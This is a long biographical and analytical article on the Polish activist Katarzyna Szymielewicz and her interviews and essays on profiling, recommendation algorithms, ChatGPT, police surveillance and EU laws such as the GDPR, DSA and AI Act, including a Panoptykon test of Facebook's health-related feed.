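# Katarzyna Szymielewicz's interviews and Polish media commentary on AI and algorithms

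## Who Katarzyna Szymielewicz is and where she comments on AI

Katarzyna Szymielewicz (born 1981) is a Polish lawyer, activist and commentator on technology. She co-founded the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish non-governmental organisation that has monitored surveillance by the state and by companies since 2009, and became its president. Her comments on artificial intelligence, in the press, in interviews and in a podcast, are part of her wider commentary on what companies and public authorities do with data about people and what European law should do about it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human-rights organisation, lists her as a senior advisor and describes her focus as algorithmic accountability, the explainability of decisions made with AI, targeted advertising and the harm to society from large technology companies' business model.

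### Training and posts

Szymielewicz has degrees in law from the University of Warsaw and in development studies from London's School of Oriental and African Studies, according to Poland's data-protection office, UODO. She then worked as an associate at the international law firm Clifford Chance from 2005 to 2009. Her speaker biography for Privacy Conference 2018, *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, shows that data protection was already one of her specialisms there. She therefore came to algorithms as a regulatory lawyer, some years before most Poles had heard of them as a political issue.

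According to the Panoptykon Foundation, it joined European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of organisations that defend privacy and other rights online, in 2010, and Szymielewicz sat on the network's board from 2012 to 2020. UODO gives her title in those years as vice-president. An older biography, LABoral's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, also lists her as a board member of Amnesty International in Poland and of the Tactical Technology Collective. LABoral, a Spanish art centre, profiled her because it showed her work *Monologue of an algorithm* in an exhibition on technology and industry.

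She has advised the Polish government in two periods. From 2011 to 2016, she belonged to a statutory advisory body that Women in Tech Summit's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* calls the Council for Digitisation. On 18 January 2024, Krzysztof Gawkowski, minister of digital affairs in the government that had taken office a month earlier, appointed her to the Council for Digital Affairs, where she served until its term ended on 18 June 2025. The 2024 and 2025 dates come from the council's annual report, Rada do Spraw Cyfryzacji's *Sprawozdanie z działalności Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji za rok 2025*.

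Judging by the same report, this post had little to do with AI. The council met ten times in the first half of 2025 and worked through thirteen topics, including cybersecurity, the digital identity wallet, children's online safety, disinformation and the synchronisation of official clocks. AI had no separate heading, but it came up under research funding and in recommendations on tools for identifying illegal images. The council's documents are also poor evidence of Szymielewicz's own views, because it adopted its positions collectively and several of its members came from industry.

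Szymielewicz no longer sits on the Rada do Spraw Cyfryzacji. Gawkowski appointed nineteen people to the next council, which first met on 16 January 2026. The council's *Protokół z inauguracyjnego posiedzenia Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji VI kadencji* (2026) does not list her among them. Several online biographies, including UODO's, still present her as a member.

Her position at Panoptykon in 2026 is harder to confirm. Panoptykon Foundation's *Our team*, an undated staff page, lists her as president and director of advocacy and strategy. *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a speaker's page from Narodowe Centrum Kultury, Poland's national centre for culture, also calls her president and lists her for a discussion of AI and civil liberties on 4 June 2025. This is the latest dated evidence of her presidency. She probably still holds the post, since there is no sign that she has left. The Irish advisory role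 is undated.

In 2024 Szymielewicz told Maximilian Henning, a reporter for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, that two of Panoptykon's lawyers, herself included, worked on EU matters and two more on national ones. Henning reports in *No change has happened, absolutely none* that she had sometimes almost regretted the decision to work in Brussels as well, since in Poland the foundation had more leverage, spoke the language and understood the media. She still defended the decision, arguing that problems in Poland stem from the practices of global companies and mistakes in EU regulation.

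### From the war on terror to technology companies

Panoptykon began as a group of young people who "refused to treat new technologies as a cure ...", according to the foundation's *What is Panoptykon*. They monitored draft laws on the internet and databases. Their first intervention concerned Warsaw's public transport, which collected extensive personal data from holders of its travel card. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which inmates cannot tell when the guard is looking and so must behave as if he always is. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used it as a metaphor for life under constant surveillance.

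At a debate in Warsaw on 30 September 2023 with David Lyon, a Canadian surveillance scholar, Szymielewicz gave her own account of what followed. The Institute of Civil Affairs published the debate as *A supervised society*, an edited and abridged translation, so the wording is only approximately hers.

She recalled that in 2009 the international war on terror was undermining human rights, and Panoptykon studied what the state did to citizens. Drawing on Foucault and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, she reasoned that if a community accepts that the state may kill someone in society's defence, any member can also be killed once society has excluded him. The foundation therefore wanted to know how states decide who fits in. Panoptykon expressed a similar concern in an undated EDRi profile, *Member in the Spotlight*, where it wished that people would be "more resistant to the policy of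 fear" and would contest limits on their rights that politicians justify by terrorism.

The longer the foundation looked at the state, the more it found companies involved too. Szymielewicz said the market and the state worked together to justify surveillance and build the tools for it. She named Edward Snowden's disclosures as the turning point. In 2013 Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's access to data held by internet companies. For Szymielewicz, the documents proved that firms with a reputation for freedom and openness, including Google and Facebook, were an active part of the surveillance apparatus. She said it then became clear that the companies' practices should be Panoptykon's main concern.

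Szymielewicz still thought state surveillance could do harm, but she argued that state and commercial surveillance call for different remedies. A state needs some surveillance to defend people and run public services, and it is unlikely to be replaced by one that needs none, so she thought the sensible course was to regulate it. She saw no such justification for surveillance in online services, where, in the translated text, "surveillance should not be part of the package". She also thought commercial surveillance was harder to resist because companies present it as a convenience, while people who encounter state surveillance at least know that someone is exercising power over them.

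Panoptykon's shift towards technology companies was probably more gradual than a single turning point would suggest. The foundation says it warned from the start about tracking by both "the state and big business". Szymielewicz said in 2023 that much of its work had been about technology companies "over the past five years", which puts most of the shift around 2018, well after Snowden. The EU's new data-protection law also began to apply that year and gave organisations like hers something to enforce, though she did not cite this as the reason.

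The older work also continued. At the time of the debate, Panoptykon had a case before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on behalf of Szymielewicz, her colleague Wojciech Klicki and other lawyers, who had reason to believe that the Polish services had watched them. They argued that the services should have told them once the investigations closed. A year later she complained to Henning that the new government was not carrying out the judgment Panoptykon had won in Strasbourg after a seven-year wait. On 5 November 2026 the foundation published *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko*, an article on the Polish army's plan to use battlefield software from the American company Palantir. The article is unsigned and cannot count as her opinion, but it shows that the foundation still deals with state and corporate power together.

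### Where she speaks

UODO lists five publications that have carried her work: *The Guardian*, the weekly *Polityka*, the national daily *Gazeta Wyborcza*, the business and law daily *Dziennik Gazeta Prawna*, and the magazine *Pismo*. CPDP's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a biography for a conference on privacy and data protection, lists the same five. Neither list includes *Tygodnik Powszechny*, the Catholic weekly from Kraków. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also mentions her expert commentary in *Gazeta Wyborcza* and, outside Poland, in Deutsche Welle, *The Week* and the Austrian daily *Der Standard*.

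These lists give no headlines or dates, and the two longer ones are so similar that they probably come from a single text supplied by Panoptykon. They make it likely that she has written for these papers, but they do not show whether she wrote there about AI or what she argued. Being quoted in a newspaper as an expert is also different from writing an article for it.

Her podcast, *Panoptykon 4.0*, is better documented. She has hosted it since 2019, and Narodowe Centrum Kultury names the foundation and Radio TOK FM, a Polish talk station, as its publishers. TOK FM had already given her its Anna Laszuk award in 2013, for vigilance and for taking up important causes that were not always easy or popular with the media. Panoptykon's website still invited visitors to listen to the podcast in November 2026. Klicki co-hosts it, so the views in an episode are not necessarily Szymielewicz's. The same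 is true of the foundation's other publications, since its staff page lists ten people and at least two besides her, Klicki and the litigation expert Dorota Głowacka, speak for it on technology law.

Szymielewicz's interviews and debates are the easiest of her statements to access. Henning's conversation with her and the Institute of Civil Affairs' text of the Warsaw debate are both free in full in English, though the reservation about translation applies to the debate text. Maciej Chojnowski interviewed her earlier, in 2019. That year she also proposed a "New Deal on Data", a plan for a more humane digital economy, and the Women in Tech Summit refers readers to an essay about it on Medium.

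### The terms and laws she uses

Profiling means using data about a person to infer traits and to predict or influence behaviour. For example, if someone watches videos every night at 3 a.m., a platform may conclude that she sleeps badly and show her advertisements for pills. That conclusion is inferred data because the company worked it out from her behaviour, unlike her date of birth, which she disclosed herself. People can decide what to type into a form, but they have little control over what a company deduces and often don't know that it has deduced anything.

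In a 2019 book, the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff described "surveillance capitalism", her name for an economy that makes money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict what they will do. She calls the data collected beyond what a service needs to work "behavioural surplus". A navigation app, for example, needs a driver's location but not a record of which shops he slowed down for. Szymielewicz adopted both terms, and in the 2023 debate she argued that the problem was this surplus, not the shoe advertisements that Facebook users had agreed to see.

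Szymielewicz often discusses recommendation algorithms and generative AI. A recommendation algorithm chooses and ranks what each user of a platform sees, such as the next video or the order of posts. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, and includes the large language models behind ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Both can use data from profiling. Critics had studied recommendation algorithms for years before most people had used a chatbot.

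Three EU laws form the legal background. All are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state, but national governments still have to set up authorities and procedures to enforce them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. In 2023, Szymielewicz summed up its principle as a ban on collecting data about a person without a valid reason specified in law. Consent can be such a reason, and so can a public policy if the state can show that the collection is necessary. She traced the idea back to the 1970s and described the GDPR as a law based on a sound definition of the problem. As an example, she said that if a government made travellers smile at the border and scanned their faces to check, citizens could say this was illegal and fight it.

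The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and requires the largest to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, for instance to elections or the health of minors. This includes risks from their recommendation algorithms. Poland was late to implement the law. *Co warto wiedzieć o DSA?* (2026), an ngo.pl briefing of 5 January 2026, explained that a bill to implement the DSA was waiting for President Karol Nawrocki's signature amid accusations of state censorship. The briefing argued that without the bill, Polish users lacked the tools to assert their rights in disputes with large platforms.

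The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and bans some uses. Software that sorts job applications, for example, has to meet stricter requirements than a spam filter. The act covers the uses of AI that Panoptykon had long worried about, such as surveillance by public authorities, and sets rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

Some people who call for rules on AI worry about present-day harms, meaning damage that AI and algorithms already do, such as manipulation, discrimination and unlawful surveillance. Others worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, a profile by Ashoka, an international network of social entrepreneurs to which she has belonged, attributes concerns of the first kind to Panoptykon: companies that track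 users and exploit their data to steer their choices, biased AI in medicine, public administration and policing, and officials or managers who use AI as "a smoke screen" for unpopular decisions. It is possible to take both kinds of concern seriously, but the evidence for them differs. A regulator can investigate a biased system using its records and its victims' complaints, while the case for catastrophic risk has to rest on forecasts, experiments with current models and arguments about systems that do not yet exist.

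## 2019 to 2022: Algorithms as a problem of business models

AI was a minor topic in the Panoptykon Foundation's work until ChatGPT appeared. The foundation's English page on AI lists only two earlier items, a summary of a 2020 conference session on explaining AI systems and a 2021 video with Szymielewicz. Her longer statements from these years, especially a 2019 interview and a 2021 essay, deal mainly with companies that profile people for profit. Both also discuss AI, but more briefly.

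### What companies infer

Maciej Chojnowski interviewed Szymielewicz for a Polish website about artificial intelligence around the middle of 2019, judging by her remark that the GDPR had been in force for a year. He began with the futurologist Amy Webb's forecast that in fifteen years only the wealthy might escape total surveillance, and asked whether digital totalitarianism was coming. The English text of the interview is probably a translation.

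She agreed that technology would soon be able to identify anyone's body almost instantly, and found it sad that EU countries had added biometric features to passports without an open debate. But she did not think that identifying people meant controlling them. She said private companies and marketers were already limiting people's freedom to choose, although they could not identify those people and did not work for a totalitarian state.

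Szymielewicz explained that companies watch what people do online, compare it with what millions of others do, and infer their traits, including motives and fears they have told nobody about. The companies then assess how reliable or attractive each person is. She said banks and future employers would trust that assessment over the person's own account. Working harder on one's online image doesn't help, because every post gives the companies more behaviour to analyse.

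Quartz's *Your digital identity has three layers* explains the same idea in more detail. The argument can be treated as Szymielewicz's because she repeated several of the article's sentences almost word for word in a 2019 interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report, which credits the metaphor to her. She said in the interview that she had devised the metaphor after hearing "for the hundredth time" that people choose to share their data themselves.

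The outermost layer of a digital profile is what people share: posts, likes, photographs and search queries. The next layer is what their behaviour reveals, such as their location, how long they read an article and how fast they type. The deepest layer is inferred data, which machines produce by comparing all this with other people's data. In an invented example, a woman posts a picture of her new flat. Her phone used to spend every night near a second phone and no longer does. An algorithm compares her with other people whose phones show the same pattern, and infers that she has separated from her partner and may need a loan. She chose to publish the picture, but nobody asked her about collecting the phone data or drawing these inferences.

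The line between shared data and observed behaviour is blurry. Quartz counts the websites a person visits as shared data, while Mozilla Foundation's *What Does AI Know About Me*, a text accompanying Szymielewicz's video on the layers, counts them as traces of behaviour. The difference matters little for the argument, which depends on the inferred data. Digital Tattoo, a teaching project at the University of British Columbia, also uses the layers metaphor to explain how a person's "data double" forms. Chatbots have since made some of these profiles readable. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, quoted a ChatGPT user whose profile recorded his average message length and classed a quarter of his recent messages as "good interaction quality".

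Szymielewicz was less consistent about whether the inferences are correct. She told Chojnowski that companies could discover people's deepest desires with great accuracy. In Quartz the profile is a "caricature", and when the Internet Health Report asked her whether profiles were inaccurate, she answered "Who knows?" An accurate guess can expose an illness that someone wanted to hide, while a wrong one can deprive them of a job. An algorithm can also be right about most people and wrong about anyone unusual, and according to Quartz the market gives a company no reason to correct such errors as long as its correlations hold overall.

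Szymielewicz gave too little support for her claim about banks and employers, naming none that preferred a behavioural profile to an applicant's word. Quartz goes further, asserting that algorithms, not people, make binding decisions about credit and jobs. The Mozilla Foundation more cautiously describes algorithms as assisting the people who decide on a mortgage. Lenders do check whether applicants have repaid earlier debts, but a repayment record is much more relevant to a lending decision than typing speed.

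Szymielewicz's remedy for profiling was for companies to show people their profiles and ask questions instead of guessing. That could work for advertising, where a customer gains from being understood. A lender seems less likely to agree. She argued that people would audit their own data well because they have an economic interest in not being judged on false information, but that interest also gives them a reason to hide true information that counts against them. Seeing a profile also doesn't help much if it is accurate and the person never wanted anyone to know what it contains.

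The GDPR already gave Europeans a right to see such data. In January 2019 Panoptykon filed a complaint against Google, alleging that it had not given users proper access. Szymielewicz told the Internet Health Report that companies were withholding what they observed of users' behaviour and the data their algorithms generated. She was sure this would change once complaints led to fines.

### "Only a code, a tool"

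In the conversation with Chojnowski, Szymielewicz blamed the business model and the profit that drives it. She objected not to profit itself but to a system in which profit is the only value and people's needs and rights are costs for a company to cut. She said this system also neglects the environment, since advertisements, searches and cryptocurrency mining all use energy that customers never see. In her view, "nothing will change" if profit remains the only goal.

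Chojnowski then asked whether technology could serve people less invasively. "Of course," she replied. "Technology is only a code, a tool." She said people could design it to do various things.

In this answer she brought up the destruction of mankind without being asked, and said she had not developed a "sense of fatalism" about neural networks leading to it. She said they could be useful for problems suited to statistical analysis and pattern detection, provided nobody used them to make moral or political decisions for people. Developers could also introduce rules during training, for instance that a system should optimise traffic but give way to pedestrians. In her view, humans had to define and protect the goals, values and legal principles.

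Szymielewicz's refusal to be fatalistic is a weaker claim than saying that the risk is low, and she did not estimate the risk. Her condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. A traffic system that gives way to pedestrians still has to weigh their waiting time against the drivers', and a bank's model that detects patterns in repayment will wrongly refuse some sound borrowers. How many wrongful refusals are acceptable is a moral question, even if engineers receive it as a number. Szymielewicz could reply that humans should set that number. But a system can still break a rule its developers set when it meets a situation they had not foreseen, and she did not discuss this difficulty, which is the one that matters for catastrophic risk.

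A more ordinary objection to the remark about tools is that technology companies like it too. Dominika Bettman, the new head of Microsoft's Polish branch, wrote in Pomorski Thinkletter's *Człowiek vs. algorytmy i sztuczna inteligencja* (2021), a magazine issue on humans and algorithms, that technologies are only a tool, neither good nor bad, and that everything depends on how people use them. She also wanted rules and more diverse design teams. But she described people who see technology as evil mainly as victims of those who use it irresponsibly, a view that suits a company selling technology.

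Szymielewicz was referring to the people who design and own the systems. On this reading, technology can be changed because people decide what it should do. It still isn't neutral, since a feed tuned to hold attention favours certain posts before anyone opens it. The Polish Information Processing Society (PTI, 2023) published an article calling it an error to regard algorithms as independent of values, which is compatible with her view.

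Her view does not easily explain harms that would persist under a different owner. Miotk (2020), in *Demokratyczna debata w mediach społecznościowych*, attributes the failure of democratic debate on social media both to the business model and to filtering algorithms, which platforms introduced to protect users from information overload. A non-profit network with millions of posts a day would need a filter too. Szymielewicz herself gave Chojnowski another example when she said she expected that governments might make self-driving cars compulsory once they proved safer and cleaner than human drivers, and so put that part of life under full digital control. If so, people would lose a choice because the technology worked, almost regardless of who had built it.

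### Networks under citizens' control

In 2019, Szymielewicz proposed "society-based infrastructure", meaning social networks, databases and other resources that people would control as citizens instead of only consuming services. She saw this as a path between rejecting growth based on technology and submitting to private corporations. It would give society access to the knowledge that commercial algorithms produce. She thought it would be foolhardy for a single country to take on the global platforms, but that the European Union could try.

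She also wanted citizens to have a say in which technologies receive public money. When Chojnowski asked about the Internet of Things, which connects household devices, cars and machines to the network, she first wanted to know what problem it would solve. She thought health care, care of the elderly and waste management were reasonable answers, but selling people more digital services was not.

She only sketched this idea, without saying who would run or pay for the networks or how to stop a government from misusing a public database about its citizens. The last omission is odd because Panoptykon started out by monitoring the state.

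It was also unclear who would force the change. Szymielewicz pointed out that the platforms depend on their users, who supply the data, choose the services and elect the politicians. When Chojnowski asked whether people could use their influence as consumers, she said "Theoretically yes" but doubted that they would manage to organise. They would have to give up comfort and take risks, and she didn't know whether they were ready to. She also suspended judgement on regulation, wanting three more years to see how the GDPR would change the market.

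### The essay on toxic business models

In December 2021, Pomorski Thinkletter published Szymielewicz's essay "W pułapce toksycznych modeli biznesowych" ("In the trap of toxic business models"), based on a talk at the 16th Civic Congress, a Polish forum for public debate. She wrote that the GDPR was good for singling out the worst practices but could not make companies change how they earn their money. If Google or Facebook asked for consent to profiling and promised a better experience in return, she argued, nothing changed in practice, and the consent became a "fig leaf" (translated from Polish).

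The essay explains the mechanism more fully than the interview had. Advertisers and political parties pay the platforms to shape people's choices. Users can respond to advertisements only while they are on the platform, so the platform designs its recommendation algorithm solely to keep them engaged. Posts that appeal to vanity, anger or tribal loyalty do this well. Platforms then compete to exploit these instincts best, which Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and founder of the Center for Humane Technology, calls a race to the bottom. Hatred and conspiracy theories can result without anyone wanting them. Szymielewicz was even prepared to believe that Mark Zuckerberg meant well, but she objected that he and his colleagues made such decisions inside a company, where neither the public nor its representatives could question them.

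She relied mostly on Harris for her account of the harm, and the essay doesn't measure how much polarisation or addiction the algorithms cause. She explained this by saying that outsiders can't look inside the platforms, so most knowledge about them comes from whistleblowers. Better evidence had become available about two months earlier, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook manager, released internal documents. Michał Kosiński noted in the same magazine that they showed the company knew of many problems it had created.

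Szymielewicz cited Netflix to show that a business model need not be toxic. Its subscribers pay every month, so she argued that it has no interest in keeping them in front of the screen as long as possible or in making them angry, and instead wants them to feel at the end of the month that the subscription was worth it. She had become familiar with the company while researching algorithms and said it could demonstrate that it acted for its customers. Her account of the incentive is plausible but overstated. Someone who watches every evening is presumably more likely to renew than someone who rarely does, so a subscription service also gains from holding attention, though less directly than one that sells advertising by the view.

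Szymielewicz proposed separating a platform's software from the cables, servers and data underneath it. Other developers could then connect to Facebook's servers and offer their own news feed or messaging service to the same network of users. A civic organisation might write an algorithm that removed hate speech for those who wanted it, or one that showed news from both sides of a political dispute. Subscriptions, public money or charities would pay for this, and only the European regulator could compel the platforms to open up. She did not want to close the platforms or persuade everyone to leave them because, she wrote, people faced with too much information need a filter and the infrastructure for communication is useful. She also did not favour breaking the big companies into smaller firms, which would probably do the same things.

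This gave the citizen-controlled infrastructure of 2019 a practical form, and it fitted a campaign already under way in Brussels. In September 2021 the Panoptykon Foundation and 49 other organisations had urged members of the European Parliament to use the planned DSA against harmful platform algorithms, and in November Panoptykon published a recording of a webinar on alternative recommendation systems. The proposal would let people get a better feed without leaving their friends behind. But outside developers would need access to a lot of personal data, including data about friends who had never agreed to share it, and the essay includes no explanation of how to protect those friends. People would also have to choose the alternative, and those who most enjoy a feed full of angry posts are the least likely to do so.

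### Kosiński and the power of algorithms

Kosiński, a Polish psychologist at Stanford University who studies what digital traces reveal about people, saw a danger that would remain even if algorithms had better owners. In *Jak daleko sięga władza algorytmów*, the interview that ran alongside Szymielewicz's essay, Kosiński (2021) used the word "algorithm" to cover law and religion as well. People have long let such rules govern them, he said, but humans write laws and can understand them. As modern AI algorithms make better decisions, people hand more decisions over to them, and as the algorithms grow more complex, their behaviour becomes harder to predict. He thought this was unavoidable, because nobody would need an algorithm whose decisions a team of people could predict. He expected that a "black box" would eventually govern society, and that if it made a mistake, people might not notice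 until it was too late.

Szymielewicz also used the term "black box" in her essay, but meant almost the reverse by it. She wrote that platform owners present their algorithms as black boxes as a tactic, so that politicians and campaigners cannot hold them to account for the goals they set, though she conceded that the systems are objectively complicated. The two positions are partly compatible. A regulator can make a company disclose that its feed maximises viewing time, and can order it to stop, without understanding why the feed picked a particular video. For the platforms of 2021, that disclosure would have covered much of what anyone needed to know. It would do little about Kosiński's fear of an unnoticed error, because a company cannot disclose an explanation it does not have.

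Kosiński and Szymielewicz also disagreed about Facebook's business model. Kosiński saw nothing strange in Facebook trying to hold people's attention, since novelists and film-makers do the same. He argued that society should regulate, educate and ration rather than ask winemakers to produce bad wine so that people drink less of it. He thought it naive and even dangerous to hope that Facebook would solve its problems by itself, and Szymielewicz agreed, but she wanted the product itself to change, while he wanted rules around it. His comparison overlooks that a feed, unlike a bottle of wine, adjusts to the weaknesses of the person looking at it, as his own research on profiling had helped to show.

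Kosiński worried about the concentration of data and money in a few Silicon Valley companies. He compared China's social rating system with the seller ratings on Allegro, a Polish shopping site, to argue that what matters is who runs such a system and for what purpose. Szymielewicz could have made the same argument. But Kosiński saw facial recognition itself as dangerous, and Stanford GSB (2021) quoted him as warning that "this off-the-shelf technology has these dangerous properties". If software can read political views or personality from a photograph, even with modest accuracy, then anyone who has the photograph can use it, and reforming Facebook's advertising won't prevent that. Kosiński concluded that nobody could guarantee privacy any longer and that societies should become more tolerant, so that exposure does less damage. He more or less admitted that this is little comfort to a gay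 man in a country that punishes homosexuality.

The novelist Jacek Dukaj posed a harder problem for Szymielewicz a few pages later in Pomorski Thinkletter. He assumed that AI has no malice, that no tyrant controls it, and that its advice makes people healthier, richer and happier. In his scenario, people can still refuse the advice, but this is only the freedom to make mistakes. After two or three generations, everyone follows it by reflex, much as drivers already follow satellite navigation. Szymielewicz's reforms might even speed this up, because people would have more reason to follow an algorithm that honestly served their interests.

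The end of her essay comes close to an answer. She warned against handing AI the tasks that people would rather not deal with themselves, such as preventing crime, guarding borders against migrants, carrying out military attacks and disciplining protesters. She called it a dangerous fiction that an algorithm would soon replace the doctor. She argued that IBM's experience with Watson had shown the limits of AI diagnosis, and that there would be no money to treat everyone whom a working system identified as ill. Medical AI has improved a great deal since then, so the point about Watson is dated, and Dukaj's scenario already assumes that the machine's advice is good. Her only response to that scenario was to appeal to people to take responsibility for their own choices, even when an algorithm offers to make them. Two years earlier she was not sure that people would give up much comfort to put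 pressure on Facebook.

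## 2023: The first year of ChatGPT and the negotiation of EU rules

When ChatGPT made AI a popular subject in Poland, the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The clearest record of Szymielewicz's early views on language models is an interview she gave in English in the summer of 2023, though she may have said more about ChatGPT in the Polish press or on the radio that year. Most of her arguments in 2023 still concerned surveillance and social media.

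### The Panoptykon Foundation's article on ChatGPT

Panoptykon Foundation (2023) published its first long response to ChatGPT, *ChatGPT – AI for everyone*, on 24 February. Filip Konopczyński wrote it. Szymielewicz and a colleague, Maria Wróblewska, appear below his name under "Cooperation", which could mean anything from commenting on a draft to supplying a paragraph. The credit does not show which of his arguments Szymielewicz shared.

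Konopczyński thought the excitement came from the technology reaching a mass audience, not from a scientific revolution. He cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who thought language models were of little use for precise information, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator". This scepticism now looks wrong. Konopczyński also declined to discuss the "technological singularity", the idea that machines will improve themselves beyond human control, and attributed predictions of "the demise of humanity as we know it" to a media frenzy. He worried about discrimination, disinformation, liability for deepfakes, the use of personal data in training, and companies releasing products too early.

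Konopczyński was more useful on the negotiations. Members of the European Parliament were considering whether to class systems that produce deepfakes as high-risk, which would require companies to audit them before launch and monitor them afterwards. Member state governments preferred to make the duties depend on where a system was used, such as in policing, education or employment. Konopczyński noticed a "backdoor" in their version that would let a producer avoid the duties by not labelling its system as suitable for those areas. He wanted mandatory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, labels telling consumers that they were dealing with AI, and a right for organisations like Panoptykon to represent victims. Panoptykon Foundation's *Publications* lists him as the author of its 23 August 2023 article on the final stage of the negotiations.

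### Language models and the police

*Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*, published by the European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil-society work on AI, is undated. The interviewer mentions a court judgment from July and a Polish election due in the autumn, so the conversation took place between July and mid-October 2023. Szymielewicz said that Panoptykon had no information that anyone was using large language models for surveillance in Poland. She still thought it inevitable that the police would use AI to transcribe speech, tag internet content and camera footage, and merge previously incompatible databases.

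An officer needs a hundred hours to listen to a hundred hours of tapped calls, but software can transcribe them overnight so that he can search the text for a name. A language model can then summarise the conversations or select those that look relevant. Tagging software similarly attaches labels such as "red car" or "man with rucksack" to each stretch of footage, so the officer can search the labels instead of watching the film.

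Merging databases could have the greatest consequences. One register may contain "Kowalska, Anna" with a date of birth, another "A. Kowalska" with an abbreviated address, and a third little more than a telephone number. A programmer would normally have to write rules to match these entries. A language model can convert them to a common format and estimate which ones refer to the same woman. The police would then see, in one place, information she had given to different offices for different reasons. If the model confused her with someone of the same name, they would also see that person's information.

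Szymielewicz used the term "language model" loosely. She said that such models, "trained for computer vision", would improve drone operations and real-time remote biometrics (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features). Neither face recognition, which compares measurements of faces, nor ordinary transcription needs a language model. Her loose usage hardly affects her forecast, but a statute that covered only language models would miss much of what worried her.

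She wanted the law to set limits on these operations and independent bodies to supervise them. She asked for strict regulation of AI in policing and the courts, with "essential levels of transparency and oversight", before such systems became "the new normal". She argued that abuse is extremely difficult to detect inside a system that people glorify as a black box. She did not specify what the police should have to disclose or to whom.

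Her remarks at the Warsaw debate with David Lyon on 30 September show why supervision would be difficult. According to the Institute of Civil Affairs' translated text, she said that Polish courts approved 98% of applications for telephone tapping because judges received poorly justified requests and had to decide very quickly. The services could obtain telecom records, such as which phones were near a certain mast, without court approval. Official statistics counted 1.8 million pieces of such data. She did not find that number shocking, since one search around a mast takes in every phone there. She cared more about whether the police deleted what they did not need. As an example of abuse, she imagined officers using a bomb alarm as a pretext to collect data from a mast in central Warsaw and keeping it for later operations. Software that merges databases would make such a collection far more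 valuable, though she did not make this connection herself.

In the July judgment, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a man whom the authorities identified by facial recognition and arrested after a protest on the Moscow underground. Szymielewicz concluded that the technology threatens freedom of assembly as well as privacy, because people may stay away from protests if they expect the police to recognise them. She wanted the AI Act to restrict remote surveillance for national security as well as for policing. Without such rules, she said, people in the EU would be in a similar position to Russian activists. She exaggerated, since EU law already restricted how the police could process biometric data, although it left governments wide discretion.

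### What platforms should disclose

Szymielewicz's answers about the DSA were more concrete. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks. The companies write these assessments themselves, independent auditors examine them, and the European Commission evaluates the result. She called on the Commission to set up a permanent advisory mechanism through which civil-society organisations could report the harms they had documented.

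That last request makes sense because a company that assesses itself also decides which harms to look for, and the auditors it pays have some reason not to be too critical. Organisations that receive users' complaints may know of problems that neither the company nor its auditors have an interest in finding.

She hoped the assessments would show which harms the design of a platform causes or worsens, and where "we are facing natural patterns in human behaviour". This was more cautious than her 2021 essay, in which she blamed recommendation algorithms with little evidence of how much harm they did. A platform could test this by showing one random group of users its ranked feed and another the same posts in chronological order, then comparing how much hateful material each group saw and shared. Outsiders can hardly run such a test on a large scale.

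*Fixing recommender systems*, a brief by Szymielewicz and Głowacka from about the same time, lists what platforms should disclose about their algorithms. Szymielewicz signed it as senior advisor to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The list includes the data a model receives about users, the data used to train it, how people or software labelled that data, and the model's loss function, which is the formula that measures its errors during training. Training adjusts the model to minimise those errors. If the formula measures errors in predicting clicks, the company has built a model that predicts clicks, even if its publicity promises meaningful connections. Szymielewicz and Głowacka called such information a "technical bedrock" for better design and policy. It would show what a company optimises for, but not how the feed affects its users.

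Szymielewicz thought everything would depend on consistent enforcement. Amazon and Zalando, a German online shop, had already gone to court over the DSA, and she was confident that the Commission had prepared for this. She was less confident about Poland, where the next government would shape the institutions enforcing the DSA and the AI Act. She described the existing data-protection authority as "deeply politicised, under-resourced and ineffective". She expected the election campaign to run on fear and hope, and told the European AI & Society Fund she was curious whether platforms and their political clients would adapt to the DSA's transparency rules.

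### The Facebook health test

In June and July 2023, while the largest platforms were preparing for their new duties, Panoptykon tested Facebook with the help of one user, whom it calls Joanna (not her real name). She has anxiety about her health and had complained of a flood of distressing posts, especially among those labelled "suggested for you". Piotr Sapieżyński, a researcher at Northeastern University in Boston, led the study. *Algorithms of Trauma 2* (Wróblewska, 2023) lists Szymielewicz as a speaker in the accompanying podcast episode, so she commented on the study but did not design it.

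The Panoptykon Foundation published the episode and an English article on 7 December 2023. According to its press release of the following day, Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023), Joanna's feed contained more than 2,500 suggested posts in a little under two months. Of these, 1,416, or just over 56%, dealt with subjects she had described as toxic for her, an average of 27 a day. One headline, in translation, was about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be inoperable lung cancer. Another was a question about whether readers' armpits itched, with a warning that one possible cause was exceptionally dangerous.

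For a week Joanna clicked "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. Then she stopped clicking and kept using Facebook to see whether such posts would become rarer, but she said they did not. Facebook's owner, Meta, however, tells users in *User Control*, an undated page, that hiding a post "will train our systems to deliver fewer posts like it".

Sapieżyński's explanation was that Joanna's history still resembled that of people who engaged with such posts, and that the algorithm treats engagement as a wish for more. The Panoptykon Foundation added that clicking the button is also engagement. In the first case Facebook gives her refusal too little weight, while in the second it counts the refusal as interest. The test could not distinguish between these faults, or rule out that she lingered over the headlines before hiding the posts. The kind of disclosure Szymielewicz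 and Głowacka wanted might settle the matter.

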